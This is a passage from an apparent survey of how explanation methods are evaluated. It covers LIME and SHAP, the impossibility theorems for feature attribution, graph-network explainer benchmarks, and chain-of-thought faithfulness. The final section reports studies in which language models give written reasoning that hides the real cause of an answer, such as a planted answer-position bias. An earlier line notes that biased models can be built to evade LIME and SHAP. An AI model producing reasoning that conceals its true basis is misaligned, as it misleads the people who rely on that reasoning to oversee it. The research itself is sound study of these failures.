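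The third study became LIME's best-known demonstration. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. Some of the change may have come from seeing the photographs a second time, since no comparison group saw them twice without explanations. The researchers had also planted a flaw, the snow, that LIME can show by highlighting patches of the image, which it cannot do for the sepia tone.

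The early evidence was stronger than Chaszczewicz's first stage suggests. The settings were simple, but the evidence included a numerical test of faithfulness and a task that people performed better with explanations.

### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes its rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a group's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as players and the model's output as the winnings:

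φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

M is the number of features, the sum covers every group S that leaves out feature i, and f(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. In other words, SHAP reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in expected output when feature i is revealed.

Lundberg and Lee used a sickness score that is 0 with no symptoms, 5 with either a fever or a cough, and 2 with both. For a patient with both, there are two orders:

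| Order | Fever adds | Cough adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 5 − 0 = 5 | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| Cough first | 2 − 5 = −3 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 1 | 1 |

The two values add up to the patient's score of 2. Both are positive, yet curing either symptom would raise the score to 5.

LIME's scores for the same patient depend on σ. If σ is so small that the symptom-free copy has almost no weight, the linear model fits the other three cases and gives each symptom −3, the effect of having it now. If all four cases count equally, each symptom gets +1, as in SHAP. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression always produces SHAP values if it uses one particular set of weights. Their Kernel SHAP software uses this regression to save computation, because an exact calculation covers every group of features, and the number of groups doubles with each added feature, from 128 for seven features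 to over a billion for 30.

Their main argument for SHAP was a uniqueness theorem. They required the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. Features absent from the input had to get zero. If a model changed so that a feature contributed at least as much as before in every context, the feature's attribution could not fall. Among explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only SHAP meets all three requirements. But no such explanation can express how features interact, so none can reproduce the sickness score, where 5 and 5 would have to add up to 2.

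Lundberg and Lee also asked online workers to divide the credit in two small problems. Thirty people saw the sickness score. Another 52 read about three men who scored 5, 4 and 0 and were paid, as a group, their highest score in dollars. SHAP divides that $5 into $3, $2 and $0. The most common human answers matched SHAP much better than LIME or DeepLIFT. Since the workers already knew the rules, this shows that SHAP divides credit as people do. Lundberg and Lee did not ask them to use an explanation to work out what an unfamiliar model would do, as Ribeiro and colleagues had with their two classifiers, or to use one in their own jobs, as later studies asked fraud analysts to do.

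### Unstable explanations

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, tested whether similar inputs get similar explanations. Near each input x, they searched for the neighbour x′ that gave the largest ratio

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where e is the explanation and the bars denote distance. If two inputs are 0.05 apart and their attributions are (0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5), the explanations are 0.57 apart and the ratio is about 11. No particular value counts as good, so the ratio is only useful for comparisons.

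LIME and SHAP both gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but for a small neural network their explanations changed considerably between neighbouring inputs and often contradicted each other. Small changes to images of handwritten digits affected all the explainers Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tried, and LIME most of all. Because LIME and SHAP run slowly, they allowed only 40 tries to find the worst neighbour for these two and 200 for the others, so the comparison probably understates how unstable LIME and SHAP are. A gradient map also changed markedly in one case where the classifier's confidence that a photograph showed a bull mastiff fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307.

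An unstable explanation may still be faithful. A random forest's output changes in steps, so a feature can matter at one point but not at another nearby, and a correct explanation would have to change too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised this issue themselves, suggesting that someone debugging a model may want every quirk reported, while someone studying the underlying phenomenon needs the parts that stay constant.

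LIME's explanation can also change when the input does not, because each run draws new randomly altered copies of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) reported that fitting a LIME explanation introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook. Developers can also design a biased model so that neither LIME nor SHAP reveals the bias.

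### The disagreement problem

More random copies can reduce sampling noise, but they can't make different methods agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

In the interviews, the data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, and nearly all of them thought the raw values from different methods could not be compared. Krishna and colleagues based six measures of disagreement on these answers. Suppose one explanation of a refused loan ranks debt (+), income (−) and age (+), in that order, and another ranks debt (+), age (−) and income (−). Feature agreement is 3/3, because the top three features are the same. Rank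 agreement is 1/3, because only debt keeps its place. Sign agreement is 2/3, because age changes sign. Signed rank agreement, which requires both the same place and the same sign, is 1/3. The other two measures compare the order of a chosen set of features.

They applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods to models for tables, text and images. The table gives some of the results.

| Data | Explainers | Result |
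|---|---|---|
| Defendants' risk of reoffending, 7 features | All 15 pairs | 10 pairs had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants |
| News sentences, top 11 words | Most pairs | Rank agreement below 0.1 |
| Photographs, by region | LIME and Kernel SHAP | Rank correlation 0.90 |
| Photographs, by pixel | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation 0.001 |

Sampling noise can't explain the results for defendants, because with seven features Kernel SHAP could compute exact values from all 128 groups of features. But some of the measures are easy to misread. Rank agreement is very strict, since two lists in the same order score zero if one is shifted by a single place. Feature agreement is lenient when there are few features. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, and random explanations would score about 0.71 on average.

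Part of the disagreement also arises because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. In a linear model with weights 3 and 1 and inputs 1 and 10, for example, the gradient ranks the first feature higher (3 against 1), while gradient times input ranks the second higher (10 against 3). Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change in a feature and gradient times input measures the feature's contribution to the total.

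Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for the reoffending model. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time it appeared and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. They often justified their choice by the theory behind a method or how recent it was (33%), by whether the explanation matched their intuition (32%), or by the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Matching intuition makes an explanation plausible, but none of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model.

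Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses described either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements between explanations at work. Of the 14 people who responded, seven had personal rules, five had no method and two used a measure such as faithfulness. The sample is too small for a precise percentage, but the answers show no sign of an accepted procedure.

In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) responded by training models so that explainers agree about them, and let developers set the amount of agreement. Users then see fewer conflicting explanations, but the training changes the model being explained and doesn't show which explainer was right about the original.

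### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what a user can infer from an attribution, for example whether raising an applicant's income would raise the chance of a loan, or whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray. Been Kim, one of the co-authors, had also co-authored the 2018 tests of saliency maps.

Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline, as in Integrated Gradients. SHAP uses a set of inputs as the baseline, so its attributions add up to the difference from the average output over that set.

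One feature is enough to show how completeness can mislead. With nothing to divide, every complete method has to give that feature f(x) − f(baseline). Let the model be

f(x) = 1 − (x − 2)²

with a baseline of 0. One could think of x as the dose of a drug and f as its benefit, which peaks at a dose of 2.

| x | Output | Attribution, f(x) − f(0) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | −3 | 0 | +4 |
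| 1 | 0 | +3 | +2 |
| 3 | 0 | +3 | −2 |
| 4 | −3 | 0 | −4 |

At x = 3 the attribution is +3, but raising x lowers the output. At x = 4 the attribution is 0, although this is where the output falls fastest. Doses of 1 and 3 get the same attribution, even though a patient taking 1 should take more and a patient taking 3 should take less. These attributions are all correct. A patient taking a dose of 3 is 3 points better off than with no drug, but +3 does not mean that the patient should take more.

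The theorem extends this to models with many features. It also requires the explainer to be linear, meaning that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the same attribution as it would if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. The baseline must include values outside the range around x that the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near x with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

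Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases, and decides by any rule based only on the attributions at x. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the guaranteed chance of answering "rises" when the output rises, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of answering "falls" when it falls. No rule can achieve a sum of the two greater than 1, and guessing already reaches 1. A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rises" achieves 1 + 0.

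The proof works by changing the model far from x. This alters the output at the baseline, and therefore the attribution, without affecting the model's behaviour near x. For any attribution, one can build two models that share it, one rising near x and the other falling, so a rule based only on the attribution must give the same answer for both.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that every SHAP value is no better than a random guess. Real models might rarely resemble the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For one-feature models f(x) = axⁿ − x with a random a, they proved that under certain baselines the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time.

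They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all the tests. On tables, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because the questions concerned small changes around the input, which these methods are designed to describe. On images, every method performed close to chance, but the image tests concerned single pixels, ten per test, and few people would read a heat map one pixel at a time.

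These results look inconsistent with the LATEC benchmark, which ranked Expected Gradients, a relative of SHAP, near the top for faithfulness. They also reverse the ranking in Lundberg and Lee's user studies, where SHAP beat LIME. This resembles Chaszczewicz's third stage, but the tests measured different things: the effect of removing many pixels, how people divide credit, and the effect of a small change to one feature. A method can do well on the first two and fail the third, as SHAP does for the drug dose.

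### What the theorem leaves open

For linear models, all the usual methods give correct answers to these questions. The gradient is also reliable for any model with a well-defined slope, provided the change is small enough. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME's attributions don't generally add up to the output, but that doesn't make LIME reliable.

The theorem also concerns attributions at a single input. In the drug example, the attribution falls from 3 at x = 3 to 2.79 at x = 3.1, so comparing the two reveals the slope. But a user who can do that could simply run the model at both doses, which is what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. They consider a test that changes a feature at random n times and reports an effect if the output ever moves by more than ε. If δ is the size of the range it searches and L is the steepest slope the model can have, the chance of catching a real effect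 is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs detect an effect of one feature 92% of the time, and the test never gives a false positive. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features, such as ten pixels under a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90% chance of detecting an effect takes about 20,000 runs. That is feasible for many models, but the user must first decide what question to ask.

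Restricting attention to simple models does not always help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features, and a positive result for explanations that score whole groups. In the sickness score, for example, giving fever and cough a joint score of 2 is accurate, but scoring them separately leaves out how the two symptoms interact.

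Ulrike von Luxburg, a machine-learning theorist, made a related argument in a December 2023 talk, described in a blog post signed Jessica. SHAP provably recovers the right contributions when a model adds up separate effects of its features, but people can already understand such models without it. In a deep network with many features, each SHAP value averages over a vast number of interactions, and the guarantee for additive models doesn't apply. Even in an additive model, the right contribution may not answer the user's question. For example, the drug model has only one feature, and SHAP recovers its contribution exactly but doesn't give the direction of the slope.

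### Attribution from stated assumptions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms, which made SHAP and Integrated Gradients attractive, are too restrictive. They prove that, for smooth models, any complete and linear method that gives zero to irrelevant features equals gradient times input, with the input measured from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a further continuity condition, the remainder is small when the model is nearly linear. They suggest that such methods may therefore share the known faults of gradient times input, such as its resemblance to an edge detector.

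Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity and drop completeness. They start with functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, choose attributions for those, and build other models by adding boxes together. Under one natural choice, a feature's attribution is the model's average output with that feature held fixed and the others varied evenly. For the patient with both symptoms, an average of this kind gives fever (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5, where SHAP gives 1 and a narrow version of LIME gives −3. Other choices for the boxes reproduce several existing methods. The framework makes the initial choice explicit but doesn't determine it. With a single feature, the averaging rule returns the model's output, so it doesn't give the slope either.

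*Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. For SHAP, the choice that matters most is often how to treat features whose values are unknown. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, but each applicant's income can be inferred exactly from their postcode. If the software fills in a missing income at random, postcode gets no credit. If it infers income from the postcode, the two features share the credit equally. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper defined SHAP using inference but estimated it using random filling, by assuming that features are independent. Two reports of "SHAP values" could therefore both follow that paper and still disagree on whether postcode matters to the lender's decision.

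### Stability of a model and method together

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, apply similar reasoning to stability. They trained three image classifiers on chest X-rays and used two methods related to Grad-CAM to draw heat maps at two points in training, for 2,430 images that all three classified correctly both times. They measured how much the highlighted regions overlapped, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They did not test LIME or SHAP.

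| Classifier | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with one method and DenseNet201 with the other. Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the method, and they want applications for approval of medical AI to specify it. They call the result a complete reversal, which overstates it because ResNet50V2 ranks last with both methods, but the change in first place is enough to support their argument. The earlier results for LIME and SHAP also support their argument, since both methods were stable for a linear classifier and unstable for a neural network.

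Stability across training is also not clearly desirable, because the classifiers changed between the two points. If InceptionV3 came to rely on different parts of the lung, a faithful map should have changed too, so a low overlap score could reflect either a change in the classifier or an unreliable explainer.

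## Explainers for graph networks, 2019–2026: planted answers and changing winners

Graph networks are the third of Chaszczewicz's cases. Researchers scored the first purpose-built graph explainer against known answers in the paper that introduced it, whereas the methods in the other two cases, saliency maps and attention weights, were shown as pictures for years before anyone tested them rigorously. If early measurement protects methods from the three-stage pattern, the effect should be visible in graph explainers.

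### Graph networks

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds or people joined by friendships. Each node starts with a list of numbers that describes it, for instance by encoding which element an atom is. Each layer of a graph network updates every node's list by combining it with messages from the node's neighbours. After one layer, a node's list reflects its immediate neighbours, and after three layers it reflects everything within three steps. The network then predicts a label for each node, or pools all the lists to predict one label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations. Because these predictions can depend on edges as well as node features, an explanation may have to identify both.

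### GNNExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, looked for a small part of the graph that is enough to produce the network's prediction. Nobody can try every part of a large graph, since even 20 edges allow about a million combinations. GNNExplainer gets round this by letting edges be partly present. It gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, called its mask value, and the network multiplies the messages along that edge by the number. The network's own weights stay fixed while gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts the mask to minimize

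−log P(ŷ | masked graph) + α × (sum of mask values) + β × (entropy of mask values)

Here ŷ is the network's original prediction. The first term is small when the masked graph still leads to ŷ. The second penalizes large explanations. The third is highest for edge values of 0.5 and zero for values of 0 or 1, so it pushes each value toward 0 or 1. GNNExplainer then discards the edges with low values and returns the rest. The user chooses α and β, and nothing guarantees that the result is the best possible explanation. Ying and colleagues derived the method by assuming convexity, a mathematical property that neural networks lack, but reported that the method often worked well anyway.

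A second mask covers node features. Setting a masked feature to zero would miss any feature that matters because its value is close to zero, so GNNExplainer replaces masked features with values drawn from the data.

For the main test, Ying and colleagues built a random graph of 300 nodes and attached 80 five-node "houses", each a square with a triangular roof. They added random edges as noise. Each node's label was its position (top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside any house), and the planted answer for a node in a house was that house. In similar datasets, they attached six-node rings or three-by-three grids to a tree. An explainer scored well if it gave higher values to planted edges than to others. GNNExplainer beat the alternatives, gradients and attention weights, by 17.1% on average. Its largest lead over either was 43.0%, on the grids.

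These conditions favoured GNNExplainer. The researchers capped each explanation at the size of the planted answer, which a user with real data wouldn't know. They also compared GNNExplainer with only two alternatives, after describing gradients as unsuitable for graphs.

For real data, the GNNExplainer paper relied on pictures of example explanations. One dataset contained 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a species of *Salmonella*. In the published example, GNNExplainer highlighted a carbon ring and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists already associated with mutations. This match makes the explanation plausible, but the network could have learned some other regularity.

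Other explainers soon followed. PGExplainer (2020) trains a second network to produce the edge masks, PGM-Explainer (2020) fits a simpler probabilistic model to the network's behaviour, and SubgraphX (2021) searches through candidate subgraphs. According to Chaszczewicz, their developers reused Ying and colleagues' synthetic datasets or close variants. In *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), Yuan, Yu and colleagues observed that the field had no standard benchmark and compiled datasets and metrics to serve as one.

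### When the planted answer is wrong

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) challenged the planted answers. A graph network may not use everything the researchers planted, just as the model that recognized birds used only the beak. Chaszczewicz summarizes the ways this can happen.

The network may have a default answer. Suppose graphs with motif A belong to class 0 and graphs with motif B to class 1. A network can compute

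score = 2 × (number of B motifs) − 1

and answer "class 1" whenever the score is positive. A graph with motif A scores −1, so the network correctly answers "class 0" without ever having looked for A. An explainer that fails to find A has described this network correctly.

The network may also need only part of the motif. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle alone led to the right prediction about as reliably as the whole house. The triangle has three of the house's six edges, so if the network uses only the triangle, a perfectly faithful explainer finds half of the planted answer, while one that adds the rest of the house gets a full score. The paper proposes searching, for each trained network, for the smallest motif that keeps the prediction certain, and using that as the correct answer.

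A third fault is that explainers can score well while ignoring the neural network. The house surrounds the node whose label needs explaining, so highlighting the nearest edges finds much of it. So does personalized PageRank, which scores nodes by how often they are visited by a random walk that keeps returning to its starting node. High scores on the original datasets are therefore hard to interpret, since an explainer could earn them and still fail a randomization test.

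Finally, the network may have learned the task badly, or its design may force it to process parts of the graph outside the motif. In both cases the explainer gets a low score for something the network did.

Removal tests need no planted answer, but Faber and colleagues objected to them too. Besides the distribution shift familiar from images, they pointed to redundancy. Suppose a network answers "yes" if a graph contains motif A or motif B, and a particular graph contains both:

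| Motifs left in the graph | Network's output |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| B only (A deleted) | 1 |
| A only (B deleted) | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Deleting motif A alone leaves the output at 1, and so does deleting B alone. Each motif therefore gets an importance of zero, although together they account for the whole output. SHAP handles this case better because it averages over the orders in which the motifs can be added. Whichever motif comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets ½.

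### Three new benchmarks

Faber and colleagues concluded that researchers should keep planting answers but do it more carefully, and built three benchmarks. In the first, called infection, the network predicts a node's distance from the nearest infected node, and the explanation is the path between them. The second concerns communities, groups of densely connected nodes. In the third, some neighbours count against the predicted label and others are irrelevant, and the explainer has to tell them apart.

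No explainer succeeded on all three. According to Chaszczewicz, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer did badly, and the older gradient-based methods had mixed results. In the original GNNExplainer study, gradients had performed clearly worse than GNNExplainer.

Four years later, He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, worked out why GNNExplainer struggles with evidence against a label. Take a network with one layer that adds up contributions from a node's four neighbours:

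2 + 1 − 1 + 0 = 2

A positive total means "yes", and a standard formula converts the total of 2 into a probability of 0.88. Dropping the third edge raises the total to 3 and the probability to 0.95. GNNExplainer's objective rewards more certain predictions, so the third edge ends up at 0. The fourth edge doesn't affect the prediction, and the penalty on size pushes it to 0 as well. The explanation therefore gives the same value to the neighbour that counted against "yes" and the neighbour that had no effect.

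He and colleagues prove that, for one linear layer, the ideal explanation under GNNExplainer's objective consists of the edges with positive contributions. In deeper networks, leaving the penalties aside, an edge's mask value goes to 1 if strengthening the edge always raises the score and to 0 if it always lowers it. This is a strong condition, but they found that it held surprisingly often. GNNExplainer therefore largely follows the gradient's sign, even though its inventors had dismissed gradients. To find the evidence against the original label, which the mask leaves out, one can run GNNExplainer again with the opposite label as the target.

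Users still run into this limitation. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) notes that GNNExplainer's scores are never negative, so they don't show whether an edge or feature counts for or against a prediction. According to the analysis by He and colleagues, edges with high scores usually support the prediction, so the problem is mainly that users can't tell which low-scoring edges oppose it.

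### Different winners

Several groups responded to the criticism with larger comparisons. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), wrote software that generates graphs with planted answers and avoids the known faults. SubgraphX did best on these graphs, but gradient-based methods did best on three real datasets that the researchers had edited so that each label had a single explanation. The eight explainers they tested generally failed when the planted answer was large.

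GraphFramEx (2022), by Amara, Ying and colleagues, instead uses ten real datasets without planted answers. It measures how removing the explanation, or everything except the explanation, changes the network's output. The plain gradient did best overall. The group also tested explainers on the original synthetic datasets, where simple baselines such as PageRank almost always beat the specialized explainers. This finding is more convincing because Rex Ying, who had led the work on GNNExplainer, was one of the researchers.

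Longa and colleagues (2022) returned to planted answers and varied the network design as well as the data. The table compares these studies with the 2022 version of Yuan and colleagues' survey, as Chaszczewicz reports them.

| Comparison | Data | What counted as good | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faber and colleagues | 3 synthetic benchmarks | Finding the planted answer | None on all three |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Generated graphs | Finding the planted answer | SubgraphX |
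| Agarwal and colleagues | 3 edited real datasets | Finding the single explanation | Gradient-based methods |
| GraphFramEx | 10 real datasets | Change in the network's output | Plain gradient |
| Yuan and colleagues | Other real datasets | Change in the network's output | SubgraphX |
| Longa and colleagues | Synthetic datasets | Finding the planted answer | Varies with data and network |

A separate study of malware analysis by Warmsley and colleagues (2022) also favoured gradient-based methods. Yuan and colleagues, several of whom had helped to invent SubgraphX, reported that it won "significantly and consistently". Their result may still be right for their datasets, and SubgraphX won one comparison run without its inventors, on Agarwal and colleagues' generated graphs.

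GraphFramEx also included a decision tree for choosing an explainer based on the user's preferred metric and the type of explanation needed. When Amara and colleagues tried it on a new dataset, the best explainer did not appear anywhere in the tree, whichever metric and type of explanation they chose. The same group was using its own framework and had changed only the data, so differences between research groups can't account for this failure.

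### How the test picks the winner

The "A or B" network shows how two reasonable tests can rank different explainers first. Suppose A and B are motifs of six edges each, and the network answers "yes" only when the graph contains at least one complete motif. An explanation may contain at most six edges. One explainer returns all of A, and another returns three edges from each motif.

| Test | All six edges of A | Three edges from A, three from B |
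|---|---|---|
| Delete the explanation: does the answer change? | No | Yes |
| Keep only the explanation: does the answer survive? | Yes | No |
| Share of the planted edges found | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

The first test favours the second explainer and the second test favours the first, so a study that reports only one of them will show a clear winner. The planted answer can't determine which explainer is better. All of A is sufficient for the answer but not necessary. Deleting the broken halves changes the answer, so they are necessary in that sense, but they aren't sufficient.

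With a limit of twelve edges, an explainer could pass all three tests, so the permitted size also matters. Some limit is necessary because the full input is also a faithful explanation, as *BAGEL* (2022) points out. *BAGEL* adds another way to score faithfulness, which keeps the features in the explanation, varies all the others, and measures how well the prediction holds up on average. An explainer that does well when researchers delete the rest of the input may do worse when they change its values, just as attention's win rate in Llama-3.2 depended on whether researchers deleted or replaced the remaining words.

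Some evidence suggests that tests can agree. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) combines necessity and sufficiency in one score, which ranked explainers much as the planted answers did on the house, ring and molecule datasets. This is encouraging for people with real data, who have no planted answers. But in the house and ring datasets a single motif determines each label, so the kind of conflict shown in the table is unlikely to arise.

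The network being explained is another source of disagreement. He and colleagues note that researchers evaluate most explainers on the graph convolutional network, a simple design. They also cite Longa and colleagues, who found another popular design, the graph isomorphism network, much harder to explain. Two networks can learn different rules that fit the same labels, so the planted answer may describe one network's rule but not the other's.

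Whether an explainer wins also depends on the methods it is compared with. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) included random explanations as controls, and on some datasets the established explainers struggled to beat randomly chosen edges on a measure of faithfulness.

### Comparisons since 2023

*GInX-Eval* (2023) applied ROAR's remove-and-retrain procedure to graphs, deleting edges instead of pixels. It includes three controls: random edges, the planted answer, and the planted answer reversed, so that the least important edges rank first. The second control is especially useful because it tests the planted answer itself. If a retrained network does just as well without the planted edges, the label didn't depend on them.

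GraphFramEx ranked the plain gradient first, but in *GInX-Eval* many popular explainers, including gradient-based ones, did no better than choosing edges at random. The main difference between the two results is the test, and neither test is clearly more reliable. GraphFramEx's measurements suffer from distribution shift. *GInX-Eval* retrains the network, which has a weakness already known from work on images, because a network that loses motif A can learn to rely on motif B.

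In 2025, He and colleagues still described the state of the art as "in flux", with simple saliency maps often outperforming more sophisticated methods. The newest benchmarks also use different protocols. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) responds to explanations that prove unreliable despite strong scores on established benchmarks. It offers better answer keys, using real molecules for which the reason for each label is known. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses no answer keys. It adapts measures from tabular data and scores edges and features separately. It used about two million explanations to compare eight explainers on ten tasks, including predicting links and numerical values, which earlier comparisons had largely neglected.

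*Measuring What Matters* mainly reports that several widely used explainers are very stable but severely lacking in pertinence, which is broadly whether the highlighted parts matter to the prediction. For example, an explainer could have both properties if it always highlighted a node's nearest neighbours. Its explanation would barely change after a small change to the graph, but might reveal nothing about the neural network.

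Graph explainers therefore still went through failed tests and contradictory evaluations, even though researchers measured them early. Early measurement did change what went wrong, because critics could examine specific planted answers and show where they failed. Most of the conflicting rankings come from different data, networks or definitions of success, so they are stronger evidence against a task-agnostic explainer than against measurement itself. The disagreement between *GInX-Eval* and GraphFramEx is more troubling, because both try to establish which edges a network relies on.

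Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem with networks that produce an explanation as part of each prediction. One part of such a network selects a subgraph, and a second part predicts the label from it. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* shows that the selected subgraph can still be unrelated to how the network computed the label. Suppose every molecule contains both a carbon and a hydrogen atom, and neither has anything to do with toxicity. The first part could determine the answer from the whole molecule, then pass on the carbon for "toxic" and the hydrogen for "safe". The second part would always be right, and keeping only the "explanation" would preserve every prediction. The paper finds that most faithfulness metrics can miss such failures.

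## Chain-of-thought, 2022–2026: whether written reasoning explains the answer

Chain-of-thought is text in which a language model works through a problem step by step before giving its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique to improve accuracy. PaLM 540B, a Google language model, reached record accuracy on a benchmark of maths word problems with only eight worked examples in its prompt.

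Researchers then began to treat the chain of thought, a by-product of better performance, as an explanation, as they had with attention weights. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 chain-of-thought papers from 2024 and 2025. In 217 of them, the method or a safety argument relied on the chain being a true account of the model's computation. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 relied on this assumption. GPT-4o saw only excerpts of each paper, so the overall figure is approximate.

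A chain can affect the output it seems to explain, unlike a heat map drawn afterwards. A language model produces each word from all the text before it, so the finished chain is part of the input that leads to the answer. Whether the answer depends on the chain is a separate question from whether the chain shows every important cause of the answer.

In an example adapted from Barez and colleagues, a prompt asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm, and also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model correctly works out that the third side is 13 cm, copies the false total into its chain of thought and answers 32. If changing the total in the chain to 30 would change the answer, the answer depends on the chain. But the chain doesn't show that the total came from the prompt, so a reader would attribute the error to bad arithmetic.

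### Planted biases and damaged chains

Miles Turpin and colleagues tested the second question in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team ordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that option for new questions. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks, and the chains gave reasons for the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. Researchers have no record of a model's actual reasons to check a chain against, so this design plants one known cause. It can show that a chain leaves out that cause, but a chain that mentioned it could still be wrong about everything else.

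Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested the first question by damaging the chain and watching the answer. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tasks. In one test, they cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. One question stated that 30% of a population own a TV and that 24% of those own at least four. The original chain multiplied the two and got 7.2%, the right answer. When the inserted mistake turned 24% into 20%, the chain arrived at 6%, which wasn't among the options, and the model chose 4.67%. (Lanham and colleagues call this the closest option, but 7.2% was slightly closer.)

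They plotted how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the chain was intact, and measured the area above the curve. A value of 0 means the damage never changed the answer. The table gives the results for six tasks, with accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Chain cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
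| LogiQA, logic questions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag, text completion | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC Challenge, school science | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy, school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% on the school science tasks. On LogiQA, it changed many answers but barely improved accuracy, so dependence on the chain didn't track its usefulness. Replacing the chain with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so extra computing time alone doesn't explain the chain's benefit. Rewording the chain made little difference, so the benefit probably didn't come from information hidden in the choice of words.

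On seven of the eight tasks, the chain of thought changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the largest model's. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questioned this conclusion because it rested on a single family of models.

The table gives another reason for doubt. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without the chain, so the two sets of answers could differ on at most about 8% of questions, and only if the 4% it got wrong were different each time. A model this accurate with and without the chain must therefore get a low score, however it uses its chains. The test shows whether the model needed the chain to reach its answer, but, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge, reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be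 faithful.

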